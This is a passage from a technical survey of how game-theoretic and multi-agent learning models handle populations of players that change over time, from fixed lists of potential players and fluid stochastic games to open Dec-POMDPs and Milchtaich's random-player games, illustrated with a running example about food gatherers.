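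Listing every player who could ever take part leaves the definition of a POSG unchanged, so most theorems and algorithms for a fixed set of players carry over to changing populations. However, two published existence proofs that rely on this method are less general than they appear.

### Potential players in game theory

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, used a related device to study games whose players don't fully know the rules, such as two firms that don't know each other's costs. In the model, chance first draws a type for each player, which covers what that player wants, can do and knows. Each player sees only its own type, but all players know the probabilities of the draw.

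Harsanyi names three things that players may be unsure of: which outcomes follow from their choices, how much each player values those outcomes, and which strategies each player has. He does not include uncertainty about who takes part, and the number of active players in his model is always n. If a player may lack a strategy, Harsanyi lets the player have it anyway, but with a payoff so low that the player would never use it. A modeller can extend this method to absent players by adding a type called "absent", for which every strategy but one has such a low payoff.

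Harsanyi also pictures the first move as a lottery that selects the n players from populations of potential players. He thinks this picture is the closest to real life, but it doesn't formally count as a game, because the players' identities must be known before anyone moves, including chance. Reinhard Selten suggested making every potential player a player. If each of two firms can have any of three cost levels, Selten's version has six players. All six choose a strategy, then a lottery activates one from each group of three, and the other four receive zero. Harsanyi calls the inactive players fictitious and accepts them in order to have a well-defined game.

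The same method works for the gatherers who don't know whether two or three of them are in the area. The list of players is {1, 2, 3}. Chance makes all three present with probability 1/2 and each of the three possible pairs with probability 1/6, and each gatherer observes only whether it is present itself. Gatherer 1 is present with probability 5/6, so given its presence, the probability that all three are there is 0.6, which matches the correct figure from before. This needs no special rule because being present is now an observation like any other. An absent gatherer also has beliefs, but it has no decision to make.

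As before, always following the signal is not an equilibrium. In the equilibrium where all three potential gatherers use the same policy, each goes with probability 0.97 after seeing a good signal.

Agent 1's value now averages over the cases in which it is absent and earns 0, so it is 5/6 of what agent 1 expects once it knows it is present. The solution stays the same, because multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change its best policy. Harsanyi makes this point about Selten's version, in which each potential player's payoff is multiplied by the probability that the player is active.

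Economists have used known pools of potential players mostly to study auctions. Bernhard and Deschamps cite *Auctions with uncertain numbers of bidders* (Levin and Ozdenoren, 2004) as an example of a model in which everybody knows the pool and a random process picks the active players. The paper's bidders don't have a single probability for each number of rivals, and they judge a bid by its worst case. They would like the seller to reveal the number of bidders in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, but don't mind in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidders who know what the object is worth to them can do no better in a second-price auction than bid exactly that amount, however many rivals they have.

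In other models, the potential players decide for themselves whether to take part. Levin and Smith (1994) have potential bidders randomise over whether to enter, so the number of entrants is uncertain even though the pool is fixed. They contrast this with earlier studies in which potential bidders don't randomise and a definite number of them enter. The gatherers' costlier game has equilibria with randomising and equilibria without it.

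Potential players can affect the result even if they never take part. *Entry and Bidding in Common and Private Value Auctions* considers firms that must pay to prepare a bid before they know how many rivals they have, and shows that a larger pool of potential bidders may raise the price the buyer pays. A firm has less reason to prepare a bid if many others might do the same. Adding plausible players to the list can therefore change the answer, unless the rules keep them from ever becoming active.

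### Players who create players

Sharma and colleagues apply the method to a game that unfolds over time and in which the players enlarge the population. They call it a partially observable fluid stochastic game. Its set of agents, I = {1, …, N}, contains everyone who could ever be present, so the population can never exceed N. The other parts resemble those of a POSG, with two additions.

One addition is the "alive" function L, which takes a state s and returns the set L(s) of agents present in it. A joint action in state s has one entry for each agent in L(s), so its length changes with the population. The other addition is a "spawn" action, which every living agent has. Spawning adds an agent if fewer than N are alive; otherwise it has no effect. In the experiments, the new agent takes the lowest number not in use. Agents can't die or leave in this version, which Sharma and colleagues describe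 as a simplified form of the general problem.

To turn the gatherers' game into a fluid game, let N = 3 and start with agents 1 and 2. Either of them can now spend a day bringing in agent 3 instead of gathering or waiting. The state must record who is alive as well as the condition of the patch, so four states can occur: rich or poor, with two gatherers or with three. There are 3 × 3 = 9 joint actions in each state with two gatherers and 27 in each state with three. The rules must therefore cover 2 × 9 + 2 × 27 = 72 combinations of a state and a joint action, compared with eight in the original game.

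### Turning the fluid game into an ordinary one

Sharma and colleagues convert any fluid game into a game with exactly N players by filling in what the absent agents do and earn.

| | While agent i is alive | While agent i is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Available actions | its usual actions, including "spawn" | only "do nothing" |
| Effect on the next state | as in the fluid game | none |
| Reward | as in the fluid game | 0 |

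Every joint action now has N entries. The new transition function T⁺ discards the entries of absent agents and applies the old one to the rest:

T⁺(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N) = T(s′ | s, the actions aᵢ of the agents i in L(s)).

An absent agent has no choice to make, so each policy in the fluid game corresponds to exactly one policy in the converted game. Corresponding policies lead to the same states with the same probabilities and earn the same rewards. The two games therefore have the same equilibria if "every agent" in the Nash condition means every agent on the list.

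An agent born on day 5 has its first reward multiplied by γ⁴, because the converted game discounts from day 1. In Bernhard and Deschamps's model, players discount from the day they arrive. The difference doesn't matter to a newcomer who knows the date, since γ⁴ multiplies all its rewards. The zero reward before birth doesn't affect decisions either, because an unborn agent can't influence when it is born or what happens in the meantime. A zero reward would matter if agents could leave, since an agent deciding whether to go would weigh what it could earn by staying against receiving zero forever after leaving.

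The seven-part tuple gives each agent one fixed set of actions, but here the set depends on the state. This works even when the state is hidden, as long as agents can tell whether they are alive. Alternatively, the modeller can let absent agents keep all their actions and define the transitions and rewards so that these actions have no effect.

Taken literally, the conversion also gives agents memories from before they exist. It leaves the observation functions unchanged, and each one returns an observation in every state, including those in which the agent doesn't exist yet. A gatherer born on day 5 would remember four days of signals about the patch. The conversion should give absent agents a blank observation instead. Even then, the newcomer has perfect recall, so it can count the blanks and work out how long the game has been running, which a real newcomer might not know.

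Listing the unborn among the players also reveals a weakness of the Nash condition. If an agent is never spawned, its value is 0 whatever its policy, so the Nash condition doesn't restrict what it would do if it were born. In PuddleBridge, one of Sharma and colleagues' test environments, an agent has to reach a goal on the far side of a barrier. When the gate in the barrier is closed, it can get there only through deep puddles with the help of a second agent. Suppose the first agent would do its part in the crossing, but the unborn agent's policy is to stand still. Creating a partner would then be a waste, so the first agent stays alone. Neither can gain by changing only its own policy, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. But if the second agent were born, it would do better to help and share the reward. Its policy resembles the empty threat in the game where one gatherer moves first,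 except that here the agent making the threat is never created.

An existence theorem for fluid games should therefore establish more than a Nash equilibrium from the starting state. Sharma and colleagues try to do this with two theorems.

### Stationary equilibrium when the state is hidden

Their first theorem is that every partially observable fluid stochastic game has a stationary equilibrium in randomised policies. The proof converts the game into one with N players, applies Fink's theorem, and drops the entries for absent agents from the resulting policies. Fink's proof allows the available actions to depend on the state, so his theorem still applies with the dummy action. The equilibrium holds from every state, including those in which agent 3 is alive, so it rules out the unhelpful partner.

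Fink's players see the state, and the equilibrium gives each agent a rule πᵢ(s) that prescribes an action in each state s. An agent who sees only a noisy signal of the state can't follow such a rule.

Another stationary equilibrium, in which each agent responds only to its latest observation, need not exist. The gatherers' endless game is a counterexample. Let N = 2 and let both gatherers be alive from the start, so spawning has no effect. This is a fluid game under the definition. Suppose it has an equilibrium in which each gatherer responds only to today's signal.

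At least one of them must sometimes gather, since otherwise either could earn 2.4 on average by going once after a good first signal. Once such a gatherer makes its first trip, the patch is poor forever, but the signal it acted on keeps coming back, because each signal has a probability of at least 0.2 every day. Under its policy, the gatherer therefore keeps making trips that lose 2.4 each. It would do better to follow the same policy until its first trip and then stay at home for good. That new policy uses memory, but the Nash condition allows an agent to switch to any policy it could follow, so the supposed equilibrium is not an equilibrium.

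The theorem is correct for fluid games in which every agent sees the state, including who is alive. Sharma and colleagues may have had this case in mind, because they write policies as functions of the state when they define an agent's value. Their version of Level-Based Foraging, a test problem in which agents collect food on a grid, is nearly such a game, because each agent sees everything, including the food and the other agents, except the number of steps left before the game ends.

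When the state is hidden, the converted game is still an ordinary discounted POSG with finitely many players, states, actions and observations. The earlier argument, which cuts the game off after more and more steps and takes a limit, therefore applies unchanged. Once the modeller adds initial probabilities b₀, this argument proves a weaker result, that a Nash equilibrium exists in policies that may depend on the whole history.

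### Subgames with private observations

The second theorem is that a fluid game with a last step has a subgame-perfect equilibrium if agents have perfect recall and everyone sees all past actions. Such an equilibrium would exclude the unhelpful partner wherever the partner's birth starts a new subgame.

The proof first represents the game as a tree in the usual way, with the living agents moving in a fixed order at each step. It then treats the start of each step as the start of a subgame. Each subgame has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem, and the proof combines these equilibria by working backwards from the last step. Finally, Kuhn's theorem converts the mixed strategies into behaviour strategies.

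A subgame must begin at a node that the agent to move can identify with certainty. The first agent to move in a step doesn't know the others' private histories or the hidden state, so it can't identify the node. Sharma and colleagues argue that it can, because everyone knows the public history and each agent knows its own private history. But if the gatherers see who goes to the patch and not each other's signals, for example, the second morning begins only a public subgame. The probabilities of its starting points depend on how the agents played on the first day, so one can't solve it separately and then work backwards.

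The theorem's conclusion is still true and can be proved another way. If the game has a last step, the converted game is a finite tree whose players have perfect recall. Every such game has a sequential equilibrium, and every sequential equilibrium is subgame perfect. This argument works even if agents can't see each other's past actions.

Sequential equilibrium also gives a better result than subgame perfection, which may rule out nothing when observations are private. It requires sensible behaviour even from agents who are never born, because its beliefs allow for every possible mistake, including spawning. Agent 3 must therefore have a policy that is optimal for it if it comes into existence, given reasonable beliefs about how that happened. In the PuddleBridge example, standing still would fail this requirement as long as the first agent does its part.

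If every player sees the state and all past actions, the original proof works. Essentially the same backward method works for Bernhard and Deschamps's games, in which players arrive at random.

| What agents see | Horizon | What a fluid game with a cap N is sure to have | Standard result behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| the state, including who is alive | endless, discounted | a stationary equilibrium | Fink's theorem |
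| the state and all past actions | finite | a subgame-perfect equilibrium | Nash's theorem, applied backwards from the last step |
| private observations | finite | a sequential equilibrium | Kreps and Wilson's theorem |
| private observations | endless, discounted | a Nash equilibrium in policies that use the whole history | limits of equilibria of finite games |

All four results depend on the cap, but they don't require the population to stay the same. Listing the potential players therefore works for proving that equilibria exist, as defenders of this approach expect.

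### Lists of possible agents in software

Programmers who simulate several agents face the same choice between a fixed list and a changing one. *PettingZoo* (Terry, Black and colleagues, 2020) describes a widely used software library that gives many multi-agent test problems a common interface. A test problem in the library can include a list called "possible_agents", which names every agent that might ever exist. A second list, "agents", names those active now. These lists correspond to I and L(s) in the fluid game.

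The first list is optional. A test problem that can generate any number or kind of agents omits it, so the user's program has to check for new agents as the simulation runs. In this respect, the software is more flexible than the formal definition of a POSG.

Terry and colleagues criticised interfaces modelled directly on the POSG for two reasons. In a game with turns, such as chess, the player who isn't moving has to keep submitting dummy actions. And when agents die or appear, learning programs have to handle lists that suddenly change length. They proposed the agent environment cycle game instead, in which one agent acts at a time. An agent receives an observation and acts, the state changes, rewards follow, and a "next agent" function gives the probability that each agent moves next. The model treats chance as an extra agent, called the environment, which has its own turns. An absent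 agent needs no dummy action because the function never gives it a turn.

The two models can represent the same games. The turn-based game takes N + 1 steps to reproduce one step of a POSG with N agents. The agents submit their actions one at a time, and the state stores each action without revealing it to the other agents. In the final step, the environment carries out all the actions at once. A day in the two gatherers' game therefore takes three steps, and the state has to store the condition of the patch and two actions.

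Terry and colleagues write that having agents act in turns supports every conceivable change in the set of agents. This may be true of the software, but their formal definition begins with a fixed number of agents, N. The "next agent" function can skip agents who are absent, but it can't select one who isn't among those N.

Numbering the agents can also affect the outcome by accident. Terry and colleagues found a bug of this kind, which had gone unnoticed for years, in a popular simulation where agents clean a polluted river with beams. If two agents fired on the same turn, the program processed agent 1's beam first, which could clear the way for agent 2's beam to reach a tile further away. When the two agents swapped numbers and nothing else changed, the further tile stayed dirty.

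Sharma and colleagues' simulations also process moves in numerical order. In their predator-prey problem, if two agents want the same square, the one with the lower number gets it. Newcomers take the lowest free number and no agent dies, so agents that arrived earlier always have priority. This rule is legitimate, but it is part of the game and not just a way to keep track of names.

### Padding, masks and absorbing states

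A standard neural network takes an input of fixed length, so programs that train agents often use a fixed list of agents even when the test problem doesn't require one. Programmers use padding, which fills the places of absent agents with dummy values, usually zeros. They may also add a mask, a row of ones and zeros that marks which places are in use or which actions are allowed.

Sharma and colleagues list every potential agent in their food-collecting problem. Each agent's observation has three numbers for every item of food, six for every potential agent and two for general information. With four items and at most four agents, each observation has 38 numbers, whether two agents are alive or all four. One of the six numbers for each agent is a flag for whether it is alive.

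For agents that leave before the end, the usual technique is the absorbing state, a condition that an agent can enter but never leave. Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021), in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, give it an explicit definition for teams. Each agent has a special observation that it receives only after its removal. Whatever it then does, it keeps receiving this observation until the whole team starts again, and its actions have no effect on the next state:

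P(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a₋ᵢ),

where a₋ᵢ is the joint action without agent i's entry. This is the fluid game's conversion applied to departures instead of births. It turns a team that loses members into an ordinary Dec-POMDP.

The filler value must be one that an active agent could never observe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by training a network to calculate the average of up to ten numbers between 0.25 and 0.75, with a fixed value in the unused places. The network can learn the task if the filler is 0, 1 or −1, but not if it is 0.4, because 0.4 could also be one of the numbers to average. In a variant called death masking, some programs include the missing agent's ID number in its row of zeros so that the network can tell which agent is missing.

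The choice of reward after removal matters more. An absent agent earns 0 in the fluid game's conversion, but all agents in a Dec-POMDP share one reward function, so a removed agent still earns whatever the team earns later. Cohen and colleagues' test problem Dungeon Escape depends on this difference. Five agents are locked in a room, and the team earns 1 if any of them gets out. A dragon holds the key to the door, and an agent can kill the dragon only by running into it, which removes both from the game.

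Because the agents share a reward that continues after removal, it doesn't matter to them which one dies. If removed agents earned nothing, each would want another to die instead, and the agents would compete to avoid volunteering instead of working as a team.

A learning method can create the same conflict even when the reward is shared. Cohen and colleagues tested PPO, a standard method, with each agent learning only from rewards it received before it was removed. These agents escaped about half the time, when one of them ran into the dragon by accident, and they gradually learned to avoid the dragon. Agents trained with a method that filled the places of removed agents with zeros slowly learned to sacrifice one member.

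Cohen and colleagues' own method doesn't use padding. During training, a network estimates the team's future reward from the observations of the agents that are still active. It uses attention, a technique that compares the entries in a list and weights them accordingly, and then averages the results into a summary of fixed length. The same network can therefore handle two agents or ten, and it can credit an agent that has died for the team's later success. The method learned Dungeon Escape much faster than the padded version did. Cohen and colleagues point out that their algorithm doesn't require a known maximum number of agents, although the Dec-POMDP in which they state the problem does. They leave finding a formal model without a known maximum to future work.

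## Second view: let the set of players change over time

Some learning methods can handle a team of any size, although their underlying models still set a maximum. The second view is that the modeller should remove this mismatch by making the set of players a variable, like the condition of the patch. At each step, the model specifies who is present, and only those players have actions, observations and rewards. The modeller then doesn't have to define observations for a gatherer who hasn't been born or rewards for a firm that has closed.

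### Players who arrive at random

Bernhard and Deschamps's games with random arrivals are a simple model of this kind. The players are identical and see the state. When m players are present, one more arrives before the next step with probability pₘ, and the players can't affect these arrivals. The model numbers newcomers in order of arrival instead of naming them in advance.

Let Vₘ(t, x) be a player's expected return from step t onwards when the state is x and m players are present. If all of them make the same choice s in equilibrium, then

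Vₘ(t, x) = Lₘ(x, s) + r[(1 − pₘ)Vₘ(t + 1, x′) + pₘVₘ₊₁(t + 1, x′)].

Here Lₘ is the player's reward at this step, r is the discount factor and x′ is the next state. The bracket averages over the case where nobody arrives and the case where the game continues with one more player. The choice s must be an equilibrium of the one-step game in which each player's payoff is the right-hand side. All values after the last step are zero, so one can calculate backwards from there. Identical players may behave differently in equilibrium, and then each needs its own value.

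Suppose a single gatherer can see that the patch is only half grown. It holds 4 units of food today and will hold 6 tomorrow if nobody touches it. The game lasts two days without discounting, and a second gatherer arrives overnight with probability p. Tomorrow, a lone gatherer would earn V₁ = 3.6, while two would share the food and earn V₂ = 0.6 each. Waiting is therefore worth 3.6(1 − p) + 0.6p = 3.6 − 3p, and gathering today is worth 4 − 2.4 = 1.6. The gatherer should wait if p is below 2/3, so if p is 0.8, it should gather today.

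The same effect appears in Bernhard and Deschamps's example, where a firm that has long been a monopoly may face a rival in the second of two periods. Prices adjust slowly, so part of each period's output sells at the previous period's closing price. Suppose this part is half, production is free, there is no discounting, and the price eventually settles at 100 minus total output. The usual monopoly output is then 50. By Bernhard and Deschamps's formula, a firm that is sure to stay alone produces only 33 in the first period, because the higher closing price will benefit it in the second. It produces 50 if a rival arrives with probability 0.6, and 59 if a rival is certain. A likely rival therefore lowers the first-period price, whether or not it arrives.

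Solving such a game by hand soon becomes laborious. A game that starts with one player can have up to t players at step t, so a ten-day game with two patch conditions requires solving 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 110 one-step games. Bernhard and Deschamps prove that a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists, and it consists of randomised equilibria of these one-step games.

Without a last step, the backward calculation has no starting point. The equation defines the values in terms of one another, and there are infinitely many of them because m has no limit. Bernhard and Deschamps therefore assume that arrivals stop once some number M of players are present. They argue that this is natural if each newcomer reduces everyone's payoff and entry has a fixed cost. They concede that it may seem artificial in other cases, but very large populations can only occur late in the game, when discounting has made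 rewards negligible. Even with the cap, they only conjecture that repeating the calculation converges to a solution.

The cap is there to make the calculation possible. An equilibrium exists without it if there are finitely many states and actions and the rewards are bounded. The earlier argument of cutting off a discounted game after more and more steps still works, because at most one player arrives per step and so only finitely many can take part before any given step.

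### Players who leave at random

Departures slightly complicate the average, because a player earns nothing after it leaves. In one of Bernhard and Deschamps's versions, at most one player, chosen at random, leaves per step. Suppose two gatherers are present, a newcomer arrives with probability 0.3, and one of the two leaves with probability 0.2. Each gatherer then faces these possibilities.

| Gatherers tomorrow, including this one | Probability |
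|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.7 × 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.07 |

The probabilities add up to 0.9 because this gatherer leaves with probability 0.1. Its expected future return is 0.24V₃ + 0.59V₂ + 0.07V₁, so the risk of leaving has the same effect as heavier discounting. A player who leaves and comes back counts as a new player.

In other versions, each player leaves independently, or players move in and out of a finite pool. All these departures are random. Bernhard and Deschamps also describe a compensation fund whose claimants can accept a final settlement or stay and wait for more, but they say this example goes somewhat beyond their theory.

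### Three kinds of openness

Computer scientists who study open systems let more than the population vary. Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *PLATO*, distinguish three kinds of openness:

- **Agent openness:** agents enter or leave, as when a third gatherer arrives.
- **Task openness:** tasks appear or disappear, as when someone discovers a second patch.
- **Frame openness:** agents' goals, preferences or capabilities change, as when an injury raises the cost of a gatherer's trips from 2.4 to 3.6.

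Only agent openness requires a changing set of players. Tasks do not act, observe or receive rewards, as *TANDEM* points out, so the state can record which tasks exist. The actions available to an agent then depend on the state. For example, an agent cannot fight a fire that has gone out. The state can record an injury in the same way.

### Joint actions of varying length

With a changing population, a joint action can no longer be a list of fixed length. Rahman, Höpner and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, replace the list with a set of pairs, each made up of an agent and its action. If N is the set of agents and A the set of actions, the possible joint actions are

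A_N = {a ⊆ N × A : if (i, x) and (i, y) are both in a, then x = y}.

The condition prevents an agent from taking two actions at once. {(1, gather), (2, wait)} is a joint action, and so is {(1, gather)} if agent 2 has left. With three named gatherers, there are 27 possible joint actions, because each gatherer may gather, wait or be absent.

The open stochastic Bayesian game, ⟨N, S, A, Θ, R, P⟩, lets the set of agents present change over time. N still contains every agent who can appear, and Θ is the set of types, which determine how agents behave. Given the current state and joint action, the transition function P gives the probabilities of the next state, which agents will be present in it, and their types. Arrivals and departures can therefore depend on what agents do, although the model has no special action for entering or leaving.

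The open Dec-POMDP, which Cohen, Dibangoye and Mouaddib introduced in 2017, applies a similar idea to a team with a shared reward. As *TANDEM* sets it out, the modeller names a finite population and lists the coalitions, or groups of members, that may operate together. If a site has room for only two of three gatherers, for example, the list leaves out the coalition of all three. A single function,

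φ(s′, o′, C′ | s, C, a),

gives the probability of the next state s′, the next observations o′ and the next coalition C′, given the current state s, coalition C and joint action a. The team maximises the expected sum of its rewards over a fixed number of steps.

An absent agent receives no observations, so its history stops growing when it leaves and continues from the same point when it returns. This avoids a problem with the fluid game's conversion, which, taken literally, gave gatherers memories from before they were born.

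Since φ depends on the joint action, a team's actions can change who is present next. But agents in *TANDEM* cannot choose to leave, so a firefighter leaves only when forced to, such as by running out of suppressant. Cohen and Mouaddib, in *Power Indices for Team Reformation Planning Under Uncertainty*, make membership part of the plan. They estimate each possible team's strength with Elo, the chess rating system, and select the most suitable team for each situation. The aim is still to benefit the team, and no member compares its own prospects inside and outside the team.

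### Rebuilding the game at every step

Saleh Abadi and colleagues let the other parts of the game change along with the players. Their task-and-agent-open Markov game is a tuple ⟨M, X, N, Ψ⟩, consisting of a base game M, the current tasks X, the current agents N, and a generator Ψ. At step t, the generator produces a new game,

Mᵗ = Ψ(M, Xᵗ, Nᵗ),

with its own states, actions, transition function and reward functions. If a new fire starts, every agent gains the action of fighting it. If a firefighter leaves, the generator removes its part of the state and its reward function.

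The verbal rules of the gatherers' game, which work for any number of people, already resemble a generator. Saleh Abadi and colleagues make such rules part of the formal model.

The tuple does not include separate probabilities for which agents will be present next. A gatherer with a half-grown patch needs those probabilities to decide whether to wait, so the modeller has to supply them another way. In the wildfire example, they come from the rules for fires and suppressant. Each agent aims to maximise its own expected discounted return, but the definition includes no equilibrium condition.

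A policy for such a game has to work for any number of agents. The learning method in *PLATO* summarises the agents present by the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of their features, then scores each available task. This summary has the same length however many agents there are, but it can lose important information. Two identical gatherers produce the same statistics as three, even though the third can make a trip unprofitable. To distinguish these cases, the method would need the population size as an additional feature.

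### A team's return when membership changes

Learning becomes easier if arrivals and departures do not depend on the team's actions. *Submodular Policy Learning for Distributed Task Allocation in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Liu, Ballotta and colleagues, 2026) assumes that arrivals and departures are also independent of changes in the state. The agents share one utility function, see only part of the state, and choose actions based on their latest observations.

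The utility function has diminishing returns, so an extra action adds less when the team is already doing more. For example, a new camera adds little if other cameras already cover its view. For such teams, Liu and colleagues prove that their learning method achieves at least half of the best possible total utility, minus some losses. These losses depend on how much the best plan changes as agents come and go, and on the fact that the method plans one step at a time.

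### One learner among changing teammates

Other researchers design only one agent and take everyone else's behaviour as given. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent has to cooperate with teammates it has never met, without joint training or prior agreement. Rahman and colleagues study the open version, in which teammates come and go without notice. In their example, a self-driving car has to adapt to the number of vehicles nearby and how each one drives.

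Their learner sees the state and past actions but not its teammates' types. Only the learner has a reward function, and an optimal policy gives it the highest expected discounted return from every state. The others follow fixed policies, so the learner faces a one-agent problem and there is no equilibrium to find. If the others were also learning, its estimates of their behaviour could soon be out of date.

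The method estimates each teammate's type from its past behaviour, predicts its next action, and calculates what each joint action is worth to the learner. For this last step, it adds one term for each agent's action and one for each pair of actions:

Q(s, a) = Σⱼ Qⱼ(aⱼ | s) + Σⱼ≠ₖ Qⱼₖ(aⱼ, aₖ | s).

The same neural networks calculate these terms for every agent and pair, so a new agent only adds more terms. In tests on three simulated problems, the method obtained more reward than the alternatives in most learning tasks and performed better with team sizes that were not in its training.

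Some games do not fit this formula exactly, because it can include only pairwise effects. Suppose three gatherers can visit a rich patch, and each gets 6 units of food if it goes alone, 3 if one other goes and 2 if both others go. If the formula gives the correct benefit of a trip with no rivals or one, it must subtract 3 units for each rival. It therefore predicts no food for a gatherer with two rivals, instead of 2 units.

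Sometimes a designer controls several members of a team but not all, as when one company's warehouse robots work alongside another's. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues) shows why it may not work to give each controlled agent the policy that would be best if it were the only one the designer controlled. In the paper's example, three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. The agents outside the designer's control choose 1 with probability 1/3.

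If the designer controls one agent, the team wins with probability 4/9 whatever that agent does. If the designer controls two agents but gives both the same independent policy, the highest possible probability of winning is still 4/9. If the two agents can have different policies, one can always choose 0 and the other always choose 1. The team then wins whenever the third agent chooses 0, which has probability 2/3.

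The objective in this model is the team's expected return, and the designer can change only the controlled agents' policies. A random draw fixes the team before each run, so the model is open only between runs. The axiomatic framework by Wang, Li and colleagues builds on this model and divides the team's value into a part that comes from the controlled agents alone and a part that comes from everything involving the rest of the team. Suppose a controlled robot can move 2 boxes alone, another company's robot can move 1, and together they can move 5. The first part is 2 and the second is 3. A method based only on the first part would leave out what the robots gain by working together.

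### Working out who is present

Rahman and colleagues' learner observes which agents are present. A firefighter surrounded by smoke may not be able to see who else is there, and would then have to treat the presence of others as part of the hidden state.

In the gatherers' game, suppose agent 2 is either in the area on both days or away on both, with equal probability, and gathers whenever it is present and has a good signal. Agent 1 sees a good signal on the first morning but waits. It then learns something about both the patch and agent 2 from its second signal.

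| Agent 1's second signal | Probability that agent 2 is present | Probability that the patch is rich | The same probability if agent 1 knew it was alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| bad | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.50 |

A bad second signal makes it more likely that agent 2 exists and has emptied the patch. An agent that knew it was alone would still go, since it needs only a 40 per cent chance of a rich patch, but one that allows for a possible rival should stay at home.

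Chandrasekaran and colleagues use the same kind of reasoning for fire crews. When a crew decides that a neighbour has gone, it replaces the neighbour's predicted actions with "do nothing". It can't distinguish an absent neighbour from one that is present but deliberately idle, although both have the same effect on the fire. Because the crew notices a departure only afterwards, Chandrasekaran and colleagues also let it learn how quickly its neighbours use up their suppressant, so that it can predict when they will leave.

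Tracking everyone takes a lot of computation in large groups. If the state records separately whether each of 40 neighbours is present, the number of states grows by a factor of 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (Eck, Shah and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by moving each neighbour's presence into the planning agent's separate model of that neighbour. The size of the problem then grows only in proportion to the number of neighbours.

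They reduce the work further with a method from opinion polls. The planning agent models a sample of its neighbours in detail and assumes that the rest behave similarly. To estimate the proportion choosing each action to within 0.1, with 95 per cent confidence, it needs to model 34 out of 50 similar neighbours. For an error of 0.2, it needs only 18. The saving grows with the size of the group. By the same formula, about 90 out of 1,000 are enough for an error of 0.1.

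With these methods, Eck and colleagues could plan for systems of up to 50 agents, compared with at most five in earlier work on open systems. Their planner uses a simplified form of the interactive POMDP to maximise one agent's expected return. Neighbours leave when they run out of supplies and may come back, but nobody new joins, so a fixed list of agents would cover everyone in this model.

### Equilibrium when the players change

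These models differ in whose return they maximise and in how agents enter or leave.

| Model | Objective | Entry and exit |
|---|---|---|
| Bernhard and Deschamps | each player's own return, in equilibrium | random, depending on the number present |
| open Dec-POMDP | the team's return | random, depending on the state and the team's actions |
| Liu and colleagues | the team's utility | independent of the state and the team's policies |
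| Rahman and colleagues | one learner's return | random, depending on the state and everyone's actions |
| Wang, Rahman and colleagues | the team's return, through the controlled agents | a random draw before each run |
| Eck and colleagues | one agent's return | neighbours leave when supplies run out and may return |

Only Bernhard and Deschamps require every player's policy to be a best reply to the others. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Open Multi-Coalition Games*, also look for an equilibrium, but they define it for games in which coalitions compete and the members of each coalition cooperate to reduce its total cost. In a power market, for example, each company is a coalition of plants, and plants may enter or leave.

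Membership stays the same for a while and then changes. After each change, the current members play a new game with its own Nash equilibrium, in which no coalition can reduce its cost by changing only its own members' actions. The agents search for this equilibrium by repeatedly adjusting their actions and exchanging estimates with their neighbours in a communication network.

To adjust its action, each agent needs to know how the change would affect its coalition's total cost. No agent knows this alone, so the members keep estimates that add up to the correct total. A departure can make the sum wrong. Suppose three members contribute 2, 4 and 6, and their current estimates are 3, 5 and 4. Both sets of numbers add up to 12. If the third member leaves, the correct total falls to 6, but the remaining estimates add up to 8. In Lei and colleagues' method, the departing member passes the difference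 between its estimate and its contribution, 4 − 6 = −2, to its neighbours in the coalition. The remaining estimates then add up to 6. This works only if at least one of those neighbours stays in the coalition.

Lei and colleagues prove that the agents get as close as desired to the current equilibrium if the next change is far enough away. The proof assumes conditions on the costs that give each game a single equilibrium. It also assumes a limit on how many agents take part at once, but not on the total over time, because every newcomer receives a new label. Their simulation starts with 30 agents and allows up to 99, and membership changes every 1,000 steps on average.

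The agents in this method respond to the current game and start adjusting again when the players change, but they do not plan for those changes. A lone gatherer who did this with the half-grown patch would harvest today, since harvesting earns 1.6 today and waiting earns nothing. In Bernhard and Deschamps's model, the same gatherer would compare today's harvest with tomorrow's and wait, unless the chance of a newcomer was greater than 2/3.

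## Third view: count types of player instead of naming individuals

A gatherer's share of the food depends on how many others go to the patch, not on who they are. Yet every gatherer has a name in a list of potential players, and in most models with a changing set of players. On the third view, these names cause the trouble. If nothing in the game depends on them, the modeller can leave them out and record only how many players of each type there are. A type is a description that several players may share, such as "gatherer with a good signal". When a newcomer arrives, the modeller adds one to the count for its type and doesn't need to have listed it beforehand.

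### Drawing players from a set of types

Milchtaich's random-player games, published in 2004, put this idea into a general form. A game has four steps:

1. Chance draws a finite collection of types, in which the same type may occur several times. The draw "good, good, bad" produces three gatherers, two of them with a good signal.
2. Each player learns its own type but not the number or types of the others.
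3. Each player chooses one of the strategies open to its type.
4. The payoff function takes a player's own strategy and the collection of the others' strategies, and returns that player's payoff.

The collection in the last step replaces the joint action. It has no order and can be any finite size, so a single payoff function covers every population. The gatherers' rule of splitting the food equally among those who go is such a function. To include a fact that no player knows, such as the condition of the patch, Milchtaich adds a fictitious player whose type is "rich" or "poor" and who has only one strategy.

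Equilibrium is also defined in terms of types. A strategy profile assigns one strategy, possibly randomised, to each type. It is an equilibrium if each type's strategy is a best reply to what a player of that type should believe about the others' play. There is one condition per type, however many players take part, so the modeller no longer has to decide whom "every agent" includes.

Milchtaich proves that an equilibrium exists if there are finitely or countably many types, each type has finitely many strategies, payoffs are bounded, and the expected number of players is finite. The actual number of players needs no upper limit.

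The framework can still represent named individuals, because a type can stand for one particular person as long as the game never has more than one player of that type. A one-step game with a list of potential players is therefore a random-player game in which each type has at most one member.

### What a player learns from being in the game

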